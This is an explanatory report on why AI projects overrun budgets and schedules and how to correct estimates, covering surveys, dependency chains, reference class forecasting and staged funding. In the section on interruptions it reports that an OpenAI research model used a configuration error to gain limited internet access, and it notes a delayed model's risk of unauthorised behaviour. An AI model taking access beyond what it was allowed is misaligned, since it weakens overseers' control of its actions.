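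Capgemini has a commercial interest in these results because it advises companies on AI. The press release also promotes "AI Yield", a measure of AI's value after all direct and indirect costs. Only about one company in five calculates this measure.

McKinsey's *Burning through the AI budget*, which summarises an article from July 2026, reports that 93% of respondents had exceeded their AI budgets, a much higher share than Capgemini found. McKinsey counted any excess, while Capgemini asked about significant ones, which may explain part of the gap. McKinsey also sells advice on the subject and writes that companies could cut their AI costs by 20 to 30% by managing them better. Both surveys show that most large companies spend more than they planned, but neither gives a reliable figure for how much a new project should add to its estimate.

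### Unit cost and growth in use

A company can exceed its AI budget because each task costs more than expected or because people use the system more than expected. Suppose a company plans for 100,000 tasks at $0.80 each, or $80,000, but pays for 180,000 tasks at $1.00 each, or $180,000. Of the $100,000 excess, $20,000 comes from the extra $0.20 on each planned task. Another $64,000 is what the 80,000 unplanned tasks would have cost at the planned price, and the remaining $16,000 is the extra $0.20 on each of them.

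The remedy depends on whether unit cost or growth in use accounts for more of the overrun. If the unit cost was too low, the company has to correct its estimate or make the system cheaper to run. Growth in use may be good news if the extra tasks are worth more than they cost. According to Technical Review Middle East's *Rising AI costs push enterprises towards multi-model strategies*, 60% of the companies in Capgemini's survey compare their total AI spending with the budget. That comparison can't separate the two causes. Companies plan to rely more on measures that can, such as the cost of each completed piece of work.

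A computing bill can exceed the plan because more people use the tools than expected, and Uber may be an example. According to a blog post by the software company Rework, which is not a strong source, Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months. The share of its roughly 5,000 engineers using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had risen from 32% to 84%, or from about 1,600 engineers to 4,200. A year's budget for 1,600 engineers would last 4,200 engineers about four and a half months. If Uber had budgeted for 1,600 users, growth in users could explain most of the excess, even if each engineer cost what the company expected.

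Computing bills can exceed the plan even when token prices fall. Fortune (2026) reports that token prices have fallen by more than 90% since 2023, yet spending on language models doubled between late 2025 and June 2026. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment company Apollo, compares this to the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased the use of coal. Cheaper tokens encourage companies to run more agents, and each agent may use more tokens per task than the chatbot it replaced. A planner who multiplies last year's token use by this year's lower price will miss both effects.

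Prices may not keep falling so fast, either. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises an informal analysis by two of its researchers, who estimate that the world's token supply is growing three- to fourfold a year while demand is growing about tenfold. If they are right, providers will have less reason to cut prices, and budgets that rely on much cheaper tokens will be too low even if use grows as planned.

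## How estimation errors spread through an AI project plan

An error in one part of an AI project seldom stays there, because later work has to wait for that part or depends on its results. A 22-week plan shows how far two wrong estimates can reach. The team costs $24,000 a week and completes four stages one after another. Data and experiments each take 1.5 times as long as planned, while integration and evaluation take exactly the estimated time:

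| Stage | Planned weeks | Planned finish | Actual weeks | Actual finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 8 | Week 8 | 12 | Week 12 |
| Experiments | 6 | Week 14 | 9 | Week 21 |
| Integration | 4 | Week 18 | 4 | Week 25 |
| Evaluation | 4 | Week 22 | 4 | Week 29 |

Evaluation can't start until the end of week 25, three weeks after the planned launch. If the company evaluates the system in full, the system launches at the end of week 29, and staff cost rises by 32%, from $528,000 to $696,000. Halving evaluation moves the launch to week 27, and skipping it moves the launch to week 25, which still misses the planned date.

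A delay may cost more in idle chips than in staff. The training run in the earlier computing example used 256 chips at $2 an hour each. If the company reserved those chips from the week the data were due, four weeks of waiting would cost about $344,000, about twice the $168,000 in extra staff cost. The expense would appear in the computing budget, where a reviewer could easily mistake it for a poor computing estimate.

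### The critical path

Experiments need data, integration needs a chosen model, and evaluation needs the integrated system. The longest chain of dependent tasks is the project's critical path, and it determines the earliest possible launch date. In this plan, any week lost on the path delays the launch by a week.

Other tasks have slack. If a separate developer takes six weeks to build the user interface, starting in week 1, it will be ready eight weeks before integration begins, so it could run eight weeks late without delaying anything. But if the work took 18 weeks, it would become part of the critical path and push the launch from week 22 to week 26.

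Time savings work the same way. If AI coding tools halved the time for the interface and for integration, they would save five weeks of work but move the launch only two weeks earlier.

### Work done in parallel

A step in a project often can't start until several streams of work are finished. Integration might need a model, a user interface, a connection to the customer's systems and approval from the customer's security department. If each has an 80% chance of being ready on time, and their delays are unrelated, the chance that all four are ready on time is only 41% (0.8 to the fourth power). For integration to have an 80% chance of starting on time, each stream needs a chance of about 95%.

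Average durations are misleading for the same reason. If four streams of work each take ten weeks on average, with a standard deviation of two weeks, the last will finish after about twelve weeks on average. But if all four team leaders honestly estimate ten weeks, their manager will probably plan for ten.

### Errors with a shared cause

Errors in single tasks partly cancel out in a project's total, but this works well only if they have separate causes. For tasks of equal size, the typical error in the total is:

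Error in total = s × √((1 + (n − 1) × ρ) / n)

Here s is the typical error in one task, n is the number of tasks and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With a typical error of 50% per task, the formula gives:

| Number of tasks | Error in total, independent errors | Error in total, correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 25% | 34% |
| 25 | 10% | 29% |
| 100 | 5% | 28% |

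With a correlation of 0.3 between task errors, the error in the total never falls below 27%, however finely the planner divides the work. The correlation makes a large overrun much more likely, though it doesn't raise the average cost. If the totals follow a bell curve, a project with 25 independent tasks has about one chance in 740 of running more than 30% over, and the correlation raises that chance to about 15%.

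The correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration, but in AI projects many things can make several estimates wrong at once. Poor data can slow labelling, experiments and evaluation. A shortage of chips delays every training run, and one optimistic person may have estimated all the tasks. A company with good records could calculate the correlation for its own projects.

Shared causes of delay are less harmful where streams run in parallel. If the same problems delay all four streams, the streams also finish on time together more often, so the chance that integration starts on time rises from 41% towards 80%.

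### A simulation of 300 linked components

Flyvbjerg and colleagues used a simulation to test whether links between components could explain the extreme overruns in their records of IT projects. They gave each simulated project 300 components, a number they based on a European bank whose investment division used 273 applications. Each component was expected to cost one unit, for a total of 300. Of these components, 148 had no effect on any other. Most of the rest affected between one and five others, but one affected 25 and another affected 75.

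In each of 5,000 runs, one randomly chosen component overran by between 0.1 and 280 units. Every component it affected, directly or through others, overran by the same amount. Results above 28.7 times the estimate fitted a power law with an exponent of 2.5, close to the 2.3 for real projects. The fit was weaker than for the real data, though, with a test probability of 0.07, only just above the usual limit for rejecting a curve.

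The result depends on the links. Without them, a project could overrun by at most 280 units, a ratio of 1.93. At least 30 components have to overrun for the ratio to exceed 28.7.

The result depends just as much on the assumption that components pass on their overruns in full. The 300 components have 450 links between them, or 1.5 each on average. An overrun of 100 units therefore causes about 150 units of overrun in the next components, 225 in the ones after that, and so on until few unaffected components remain. If each component passed on only half of its overrun, the same 100 units would cause 75, then 56, and the whole chain would average at most about 400 units. If each passed on a quarter, the total would be about 160. Overruns shrink from one step to the next once components pass on less than two-thirds. Flyvbjerg and colleagues call full transmission a simplification, which they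 made partly because no theory or data showed how large the knock-on effects should be.

The researchers also chose the sizes of the extreme overruns. They took the limit of 280 from the worst project in their records but applied it to a single component, so the first overrun averages 140 times what that component should cost. With a limit of 2.8, a project would cost at most 3.8 times its estimate, even if all 300 components overran.

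The simulated projects did far worse than real ones, and all of them overran. Across resamples of the results, an average of 881 of the 5,000 simulated projects, or 18%, fell in the power-law tail, which typically began at around 30 times the estimate. The tail's size and starting point both varied widely. Only about 16 of the 4,677 real projects, or 0.3%, should exceed 28.7 times their estimates, according to the formula fitted to their records.

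Flyvbjerg and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the mechanism on real projects. They also suggest that managers' efforts to contain overruns may achieve little, because the simulation included no such efforts and still gave results comparable to the real ones. The exponents are comparable, but extreme overruns were far more common in the simulation, so managers could well have contained overruns in real projects.

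The simulation is most useful as a reason to look for the component with 75 links, which in an AI project is often the training data. The delay from a fault in the data depends on when the team finds it. A fault that takes two weeks to repair adds two weeks if the team finds it during the data stage. If the team finds the fault during integration, they may also have to repeat three weeks of experiments and a week of integration, for a total delay of six weeks.

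### Adding people to a late project

A manager whose project is running late may hire more people. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of an IBM operating system, warned in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later, which is now known as Brooks's law. The existing staff have to train the newcomers, and a larger team spends more time on coordination. Six people form 15 pairs who may need to talk to each other, while nine people form 36.

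Suppose the team in the 22-week plan has six members, each paid $4,000 a week. Integration starts at the end of week 21 and needs 24 person-weeks of work, so the team would finish in four weeks. The manager adds three people. For three weeks, the newcomers produce nothing and each takes up half of a colleague's time. After that, all nine spend 10% of their time on coordination and the rest on integration. Integration now takes 4.3 weeks instead of four and costs about $59,000 more.

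Hiring earlier can help. If the three had joined at the end of week 8, when the data were first overdue, the launch would come about four weeks earlier under the same assumptions, in week 25 instead of week 29. But the team must be able to divide the work, and experiments often can't be divided because each depends on the result of the last. Brooks called his law an outrageous oversimplification, and it is best taken as a warning about late hiring. AI agents need less training than new employees, but somebody still has to check their work.

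### Early finishes that save no time

A late stage delays the next one, but finishing early doesn't always let the next one start sooner. The historian C. Northcote Parkinson wrote in 1955 that work expands to fill the time available for its completion. A team that has eight weeks to prepare data but could deliver it after seven may spend the last week on more cleaning. Even if it delivers early, the people who run the experiments may be busy with other work until week 9.

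A project can run late even when nobody's estimate is biased, because a late stage can delay the next one, while an early finish doesn't always let the next one start sooner. Suppose a project has four consecutive stages, each equally likely to take a week less or a week more than planned. If every stage can start as soon as the one before it ends, the project finishes on time on average. If no stage can start before its planned date, the project finishes a week late on average.

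Parkinson's law also hides overestimates, because the recorded time matches the estimate. *Monitoring Effort Overruns in Software Maintenance* (Pluutus, 2026), a Leiden University thesis, examined 1,623 completed change requests from a five-year project at the software company Netcompany. Developers logged exactly the estimated hours for 15.3% of them. Including those within a quarter of an hour of the estimate raised the share only to 16.6%. So many exact matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, but they don't prove that developers used up spare time, because developers also indicated that people sometimes round or adjust the hours they record. Either way, a company that judges its estimates by such records will think the estimates are more accurate than they are.

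### Re-estimating after the money is spent

A wrong estimate does less damage if someone corrects it while there is still time to change the plan. At Netcompany, the estimate for a change request was also the budget the client had approved. Developers or managers revised 45% of these estimates at least once, but 46.8% of the updates came after the work had exceeded the current estimate. Only 28.3% came before the team had used three-quarters of it. Over five years, developers logged 7,602 hours beyond the current estimates, or 14.4% of all their hours. That is about 950 eight-hour working days. Pluutus reports about 317 working days, but that figure assumes 24-hour days.

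The timing of the updates doesn't show when developers first realised they needed more time. In interviews, a senior engineer and a team leader explained that the system records a new estimate only when the client approves it, which can take weeks. To request approval, the team has to prepare an itemised list of the remaining work. Meanwhile, developers usually put less urgent tasks on hold but keep working on urgent ones, so the hours continue to mount.

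Developers also contributed to the delay because they did not continuously track how much of an estimate they had used, and often saw the remaining budget only when they logged their hours. Pluutus tested a simple warning whenever a task had used 75% of its current estimate. It caught 62% of overruns, and 56% of its warnings were correct. The warning doesn't show whether a task is nearly finished or barely begun, so someone still has to look at the remaining work.

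These were maintenance tasks for one client, not AI projects, but a machine learning team can make the same check. In the 22-week plan, the data stage has used 75% of its estimated time by the end of week 6, when the work is only half done. A manager who asks about progress at that point learns of the delay six weeks earlier than one who waits for the data to arrive.

The manager also has to decide whether to revise the other estimates because the data were late. If the remaining estimates are sound, the four lost weeks move the launch to week 26. But if errors correlate at 0.3 and are typically the same size in every stage, a 50% overrun on data suggests a 15% overrun on the rest. The remaining 14 weeks then become about 16, and the expected launch moves to week 28.

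### Cutting evaluation

Evaluation is the easiest stage to shorten when a project is late, because it comes last and the product already seems to work. A fixed price gives the supplier another reason to shorten it, because the supplier has to pay for any extra work.

The effects of a shorter evaluation may not appear until much later. If a serious fault occurs once in every 1,000 uses, a team that runs 2,000 tests has a 14% chance of missing it, while a team that runs 1,000 has a 37% chance. The project's records will still look better, because halving the planned evaluation reduces the 22-week project's overrun from 32% to 23%, and any later repairs are paid for from the operating budget.

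In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models for dangerous abilities. Testers had previously had months. People familiar with the testing blamed competition. OpenAI said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating tests. Automated tests can cover more cases in less time, so the number of days alone doesn't show how thorough the testing was. The article gave no evidence that OpenAI had shortened its tests to make up for earlier delays.

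### Delays to AI models in 2025 and 2026

Companies seldom publish their internal estimates, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a model was late because its developers had underestimated the work. In May 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed Behemoth, then its largest language model, from April to June and later to the autumn or beyond, and that engineers were struggling to improve it enough. Their work resembles the search for a successful experiment, which can take a hard-to-predict amount of time, but the delay alone doesn't show what Meta had estimated or why.

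In September 2026 OpenAI delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns among its researchers. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

The 22-week plan leaves no time for a failed evaluation. If the system has a 30% chance of failing each evaluation, and each failure requires three weeks of repairs and another four-week evaluation, failures add three weeks to the project on average. The expected launch date is then week 25, even if every stage takes as long as planned.

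Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model, the long first phase in which a model learns from large amounts of text, from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said the company was not responding to a particular incident. By this account, the delay was a deliberate choice, not an estimation error.

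The decision will also affect other plans at Anthropic, which is moving more than 100 technical employees from areas such as pretraining and reinforcement learning to alignment work. Any estimate that relied on those people is now out of date. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. A team that planned to use the new model from its first day has to allow two more weeks or start with an older one.

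### Interruptions that task lists omit

A project can run late even if every listed task takes as long as estimated. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, as it describes in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Reuters explains in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) that a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. During the pause, OpenAI said it would resume training only when confident that it had additional safeguards, so its own teams could not have known how long the pause would last.

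An 11-day pause would add about $38,000 in staff cost to the 22-week project. If 256 reserved chips also stood idle, they would cost another $135,000, as much as the whole training run in the earlier example. OpenAI's actual losses may have been proportionally smaller, because a large company can use idle staff and chips for other work.

This was OpenAI's second pause in two months. In August it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release, and had paused its largest training run. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that a new monitoring system added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. If it had covered all of the roughly $700,000 of computing in the earlier $1 million project, it would have added about $140,000.

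No planner could have listed the September incident in advance, so only a contingency allowance could have covered it. The new safety work, however, will recur. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. If a company adopts that rule, writing and reviewing the documents becomes part of the critical path, and future estimates need to include it.

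## Methods for correcting estimates and how well they work

A planner can't list an interruption like OpenAI's pause in advance, but the actual costs of past projects include any interruptions they had. In their 1977 report, Kahneman and Tversky named the planning fallacy and described how to use such cost records.

### Kahneman and Tversky's procedure

Their main example is a publisher who wants to predict how many copies a book will sell:

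1. Choose a reference class, meaning a group of similar cases with known results. Books by the same author may be too few, and all hardback novels too varied, so the publisher might choose books on the same topic.
2. Find the average and the spread of results in that class. Here the average is 4,000 copies.
3. Make an intuitive estimate from the details of the case. The publisher likes the manuscript and predicts 12,000.
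4. Judge how well such estimates predict results. The publisher expects to be right 80% of the time about which of two manuscripts will sell more. Doubling that share and subtracting one gives a rough correlation of 0.6.
5. Move the estimate towards the class average:

Corrected estimate = average + correlation × (intuitive estimate − average)

The result is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800 copies. If the publisher's impressions had no predictive value, the best estimate for every book would be 4,000 copies.

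The costs of two development projects may be hard to compare, so Kahneman and Tversky suggested comparing percentage overruns. Suppose similar software projects cost 1.54 times their estimates on average, and a team expects its own project to cost exactly what it estimated. If such expectations correlate with the results at 0.3, the corrected ratio of cost to estimate is 1.54 − 0.3 × 0.54, or 1.38. Kahneman and Tversky presented the procedure as a suggestion because nobody had systematically evaluated it.

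### Reference class forecasting

Governments have since adopted a simpler version called reference class forecasting. The planner collects data on similar finished projects, works out the distribution of their overrun ratios and uses it to adjust the new estimate. According to *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017), the method assumes that the new project will do no better or worse than the old ones. This amounts to setting Kahneman and Tversky's correlation to zero.

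Suppose a company has estimated a project at $1 million, and its ten most similar past projects had overrun ratios of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.7, 2.3 and 4.0. Half of them cost no more than 1.15 times their estimates, and eight of the ten cost no more than 1.7 times. The company can use these ratios to calculate three figures:

| Figure | Amount | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| P50 | $1.15 million | The project manager's working budget |
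| Mean | $1.54 million | Deciding whether the project is worth its cost, or budgeting for many projects |
| P80 | $1.7 million | The funding limit for one project that must not run out of money |

A company that budgeted ten such projects at their P50 estimates would set aside $11.5 million and spend $15.4 million on average. Jørgensen accepts a single figure as long as the estimator explains where it lies in the distribution.

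The $550,000 between the P50 and the P80 is contingency. If the project manager controls it, the team may spend it on extra features. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 61 papers, describes a proposal to manage contingency in several layers so that it remains available for real problems. The planner also has to apply the ratios to the same kind of estimate that the records used. If the new estimate already includes a contingency and the old ones didn't, the adjustment counts the same risks twice.

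The method has the advantage of covering risks nobody has identified, according to the *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), which concerns a Canadian hydroelectric scheme. Critics cited in Cantarelli and colleagues' review object that past data can't give the probability of something truly unforeseen. The records do allow for surprises about as frequent and costly as those of the past, but if a company's old projects never had to stop for a safety review, its ratios will include no allowance for one.

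### Tests of the method

The best field evidence comes from transport. The UK made reference class forecasting mandatory for large public projects in 2003. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) examined 39 large British transport projects approved after that date and found an average overrun of 5%. An earlier government study of 50 large public projects had found 38%. The British budgets were meant to give each project a 50% chance of staying within them, and 62% of the projects did. Of 68 American projects planned without the method, only 53% stayed within budgets meant to give them a 70% chance.

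These results show that the British budgets became more realistic, but they don't show that the projects became cheaper. For example, a project that costs $1.38 million is 38% over a $1 million budget but only 5% over a $1.31 million budget. The earlier study also covered other kinds of public projects, so differences between the projects may explain part of the improvement. Individual estimates were still often far off, and the worst British project overran its budget by 176%.

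Most of the comparisons in Cantarelli and colleagues' review also favour the method. In Iceland, however, a researcher saw no urgent need for it because the road administration's estimates were already fairly accurate. A long-term study of a Danish megaproject found no improvement and attributed this to the political process around the estimates. For 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, raising every estimate would have prevented some loss-making dams but also blocked some worthwhile ones, with no overall economic gain.

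Shmueli, Pliskin and Fink (2016) describe an experiment in *Can the outside-view approach improve planning decisions in software development projects?* Participants estimated development times and chose features for a project with a fixed duration. Some saw how long past work had taken, and some took the role of a consultant instead of a developer. Both changes reduced underestimation and the tendency to plan too many features, but neither eliminated them. Jørgensen likewise concludes that software estimates become more accurate when estimators can use similar past projects.

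Records of past projects are a better basis for estimates than memory. In *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future* (Friesdorf, 2020), people recalled similar personal projects before predicting when they would finish a current one. This made their predictions less optimistic in three of four studies. But in one study, students remembered finishing past projects about a quarter of a day earlier than predicted, and then finished their current ones almost half a day later than predicted.

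### Limits of the method

Finding enough good data takes more time than any other part of reference class forecasting, according to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013). The planner also has to decide which projects are similar. A study of 52 projects, described in Cantarelli and colleagues' review, found that matching projects on more characteristics made forecasts more accurate but left fewer projects in each class, which made the results less reliable. Organisations without better data can start from the standard uplifts that HM Treasury, the UK finance ministry, publishes for this purpose in its *Green Book supplementary guidance*. Homes England, the English housing agency, commissioned research to develop adjustments for its own kinds of projects.

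Small samples make the results look more certain than they are. The ratios of the ten old projects in the example divide the possible values into 11 ranges. If the new project resembles the old ones, its ratio is equally likely to fall in any of these ranges. Three of them lie above 1.7, so the project has a 27% chance of exceeding the supposed P80, not 20%. The mean is even less reliable. Without the project that cost four times its estimate, the mean falls from 1.54 to 1.27, while the median falls only from 1.15 to 1.1. With a heavy tail like the one in Flyvbjerg and colleagues' IT records, a sample of ten will often miss the extreme projects that account for much of the true mean.

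No sponsor will add a 300% uplift to every budget to guard against an extreme overrun. Flyvbjerg and a co-author therefore advise planners to find and prevent the causes of the worst overruns. But Cantarelli and colleagues point out that nobody has established how much a given precaution should reduce the uplift.

Sponsors can find even moderate uplifts hard to accept. Based on past data, a rail project's estimate needs an extra 40% for an even chance of staying within budget, and 68% to reduce the risk of an overrun to 10%. A sponsor might agree to 20 or 30% as a compromise. Cantarelli and colleagues worry that this could be too little to prevent an overrun but enough to encourage extra spending.

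Planners may also learn to offset the uplift. Someone who wants approval for $1 million and expects a 15% uplift can submit an estimate of $870,000. If many planners do this, their projects will show larger overruns and the next uplift will have to be higher. Flyvbjerg thought the method had little potential where political motives were the main cause of low estimates. Kahneman disagreed and told Park that it should also work against deception if independent agencies check the estimates. Cantarelli and colleagues recommend that a separate team apply the uplifts. That team should also compare the original estimate with the costs of past projects, because an estimate lowered to offset the uplift will look unusually low for the amount of work.

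### Ranges from past errors

Estimators can also use past overrun ratios to set a range, instead of relying on developers' intuitive ranges, which are usually much too narrow. In the example, the ratios run from 0.8 to 4.0, and the next similar project has a 9-in-11 (82%) chance of having a ratio in that range. An 80% range for the $1 million project is therefore about $0.8 million to $4 million. More records would allow a narrower range if most ratios were close to the middle.

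Knowing the details of a project justifies less narrowing than people expect. Under standard statistical assumptions, Kahneman and Tversky calculate the width as:

Width for one project = width for the class × √(1 − correlation²)

If the correlation between estimates and results is 0.4, the range for one project should still be 92% as wide as the range for its class.

*Evaluation of Probabilistic Project Cost Estimates*, by Jørgensen and his co-authors, found that organisations can produce realistic cost ranges. The P50 estimates for 69 large Norwegian government projects were quite accurate, and the ranges contained roughly the right share of actual costs. But the ranges did not show which projects were riskier, so a manager could not have used them to decide which projects needed closer attention.

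### Checklists and combined estimates

A checklist reminds estimators of work they often forget. Jørgensen considers checklists one of the best-documented ways to improve estimates, especially when a company tailors them to what its past estimates left out. A machine learning team's list might include getting permission to use data, relabelling data and running a second evaluation in case the first fails.

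Other changes to the way people plan have less consistent effects. Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016), in *Backward planning*, asked people to plan from the finished task back to the present. In all four experiments, this led to later predicted finishing dates than planning forwards did. They also report that earlier studies of breaking tasks into parts or thinking about obstacles had mixed results, and that a very detailed plan sometimes made people more optimistic. This research mostly concerns when people finish personal tasks, not how many hours they work.

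Averaging several people's estimates cancels some of their errors, as long as the errors have separate causes. If four people have typical errors of 40%, the typical error of their average is 20% if the errors are independent, but about 32% if their correlation is 0.5. Averaging therefore works better when the estimators have different backgrounds and give their figures before discussing them. Discussion can then bring out tasks that only one of them thought of. Jørgensen found no evidence that groups estimating software take bigger risks or that their members simply conform to each other's views.

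Jørgensen warns that researchers have found no reliable way to undo the influence of a number like the client's budget once an estimator has seen it, so it matters to keep the budget from estimators. A colleague who won't be estimating can remove the budget and the desired date from the specification. The benefit in practice may be modest, because the effects were weak in the field experiment with outsourcing companies.

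### Formal models and experts

Estimation models aren't necessarily more accurate than experts, even though experts can get tired or try to please a client. Jørgensen (2007), in *Forecasting of Software Development Work Effort*, reviewed 16 studies that compared the two. Experts were more accurate on average in ten studies and models in six. The six field studies were evenly split between experts and models, with no large differences in accuracy.

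Models tended to do better when researchers had fitted them to the company's own projects. Experts often knew things that were not in the models, such as which developer had already done a similar task. In the two studies that compared the best expert with the best model, the expert did better, but the worst expert did worse than every model.

A company can use past accuracy to choose its estimators. Among 20 experienced software professionals, the correlation between accuracy on past and future tasks was 0.40. Comparing two people's past errors would have correctly identified the more over-optimistic one 68% of the time.

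Four of the 16 studies tested combinations of experts and models. The combinations were about as accurate as the best single method in each study, which is useful because a company rarely knows in advance which method will be best.

### Estimating less, and later

In agile development, a team plans only the next few weeks in detail and uses its results to plan the rest. Suppose a product needs 120 features of similar size, and the team finishes 8, 10 and 9 in its first three two-week sprints. At that average of nine per sprint, the remaining 93 will take just over ten more sprints. This forecast uses the project's own record as its reference class, and it will be too low if the team did the easy features first or the customer adds new ones.

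Jørgensen recommends asking whether an estimate is necessary, because a low one can lead to poor quality and rework, and a high one can reduce productivity. If a company can wait, he advises postponing the estimate until more is known. Waiting doesn't guarantee a better estimate, since Little found that the range of uncertainty hardly narrowed as projects went on. Sponsors also need a figure before they approve a project. The UK government's *Cost estimating guidance* advises giving a range that should narrow as the work develops, and using the current estimate whenever someone decides whether to continue.

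### Trials and staged funding for machine learning

A machine learning team can often reduce its uncertainty cheaply before committing to the full project. It might start with a small data audit, checking that it is allowed to use the data, inspecting a random sample of records and having two people label some of them. If none of 300 random records has a particular fault, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all records do.

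Suppose a $400,000 project will bring in $700,000 if the data are good enough and nothing if they aren't, and the company thinks there is a 60% chance that they are. Starting the project without checking the data gives an average profit of $20,000. A $15,000 audit beforehand that detects bad data four times out of five and never rejects good data raises the average profit to $133,000, because the company can usually avoid spending $400,000 on a project that would bring in nothing.

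If the data pass, the team can run a pilot that trains models on increasing amounts of data to estimate the learning curve. In the earlier example, two curves fitted the results up to 4,000 examples almost equally well, but one predicted that the model would need 39,000 examples to reach the target and the other predicted 147,000. At 32,000 examples, the curves predict errors of 8.4% and 9.6%, and a test set of 5,000 examples would usually be enough to tell these apart. A company that buys labels in stages can therefore find out which curve is right before it buys the last 115,000 labels.

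A time-limited trial fixes the cost and leaves the result open. The sponsor also needs a rule for when to stop. Suppose each experiment costs $10,000, success is worth $100,000, and the team is 80% sure that the target is achievable. If it is, each experiment has a 20% chance of success. Another experiment is worth paying for only while its chance of success is at least 10%. That chance starts at 16% and falls to 9% after seven failures, so the team should stop there:

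| Limit | Chance of success | Average cost | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 experiments | 63% | $46,000 | $18,000 |
| 20 experiments | 79% | $80,000 | about zero |

The longer search succeeds more often, but the extra experiments cost more than the extra successes are worth. It is best to agree on the limit beforehand, because after seven failures the team may be reluctant to give up and will probably have another idea to try.

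The probabilities in these examples are assumptions, and a real team would have to guess them. The practitioners advise starting with a fixed research period but don't show how much money this saves. Cantarelli and colleagues suggest studying how pre-agreed "quit/kill criteria" could work alongside reference class forecasting.

### Old records when AI writes the code

AI tools make old figures for hours per feature unreliable, but the ratio of actual to estimated hours may stay reliable for longer. If AI halves both the estimate and the actual work, the ratio stays the same. Jørgensen found little change in estimation accuracy between the 1980s and the surveys of the early 2000s, although programming changed a great deal in that time.

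The overrun ratio (actual time divided by estimated time) will change if developers misjudge how much time AI saves. In METR's first trial, developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. That error would turn an otherwise accurate estimate into an overrun ratio of 1.57. If a company divides its estimates by three, in line with the typical claim in METR's 2026 survey, but the work takes half as long as before, the ratio will be 1.5.

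Overrun ratios can rise even if nobody misjudges AI's effect. Suppose a project consists of 500 estimated hours of programming, which usually takes 1.2 times its estimate, and 500 hours of other work, which usually takes 1.5 times. The overall ratio is 1.35. If AI halves the programming and the estimate allows for this, the project should take 1,050 hours against an estimate of 750, a ratio of 1.4, because the work that overruns more is now a larger share of the total. Companies should therefore record programming separately from data work, meetings and approvals, and trust the old ratios for programming least.

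A company can check whether its old records still apply. If nothing has changed, each new project has about an even chance of finishing below the old median ratio. Six in a row would finish below it only about once in 64 times, so a company that sees this should give recent projects more weight. Until it has enough recent projects, expert judgement may be more useful than a formula. Jørgensen cites research in other fields in which judgement gave better forecasts than statistical models when conditions were changing, but worse ones when they were stable.

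### Language models as estimators

A company could also ask a language model for an estimate. The 2026 results on agents forecasting their own running time and token use are a reason to treat such estimates with caution, but they don't show how well models estimate projects that people carry out.

Kahneman and Tversky's correction works for both people's and models' forecasts. Suppose similar tasks use 2 million tokens on average and an agent forecasts 500,000, which is 1.5 million below average. If the correlation between forecasts and actual use is 0.39, the highest that Bai and colleagues found, the corrected forecast is 2 − 0.39 × 1.5, or about 1.4 million tokens. A company needs its own log of forecasts and results to find the right average and correlation, and should check both again whenever it changes models.

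Asking the same model several times is a poor way to get independent estimates. If the errors of five answers have a correlation of 0.8, averaging them reduces the typical error by only 8%. Combining one answer from a model with a developer's estimate and the overrun ratios of past projects will probably help more, because errors in these three sources are less likely to have the same cause.
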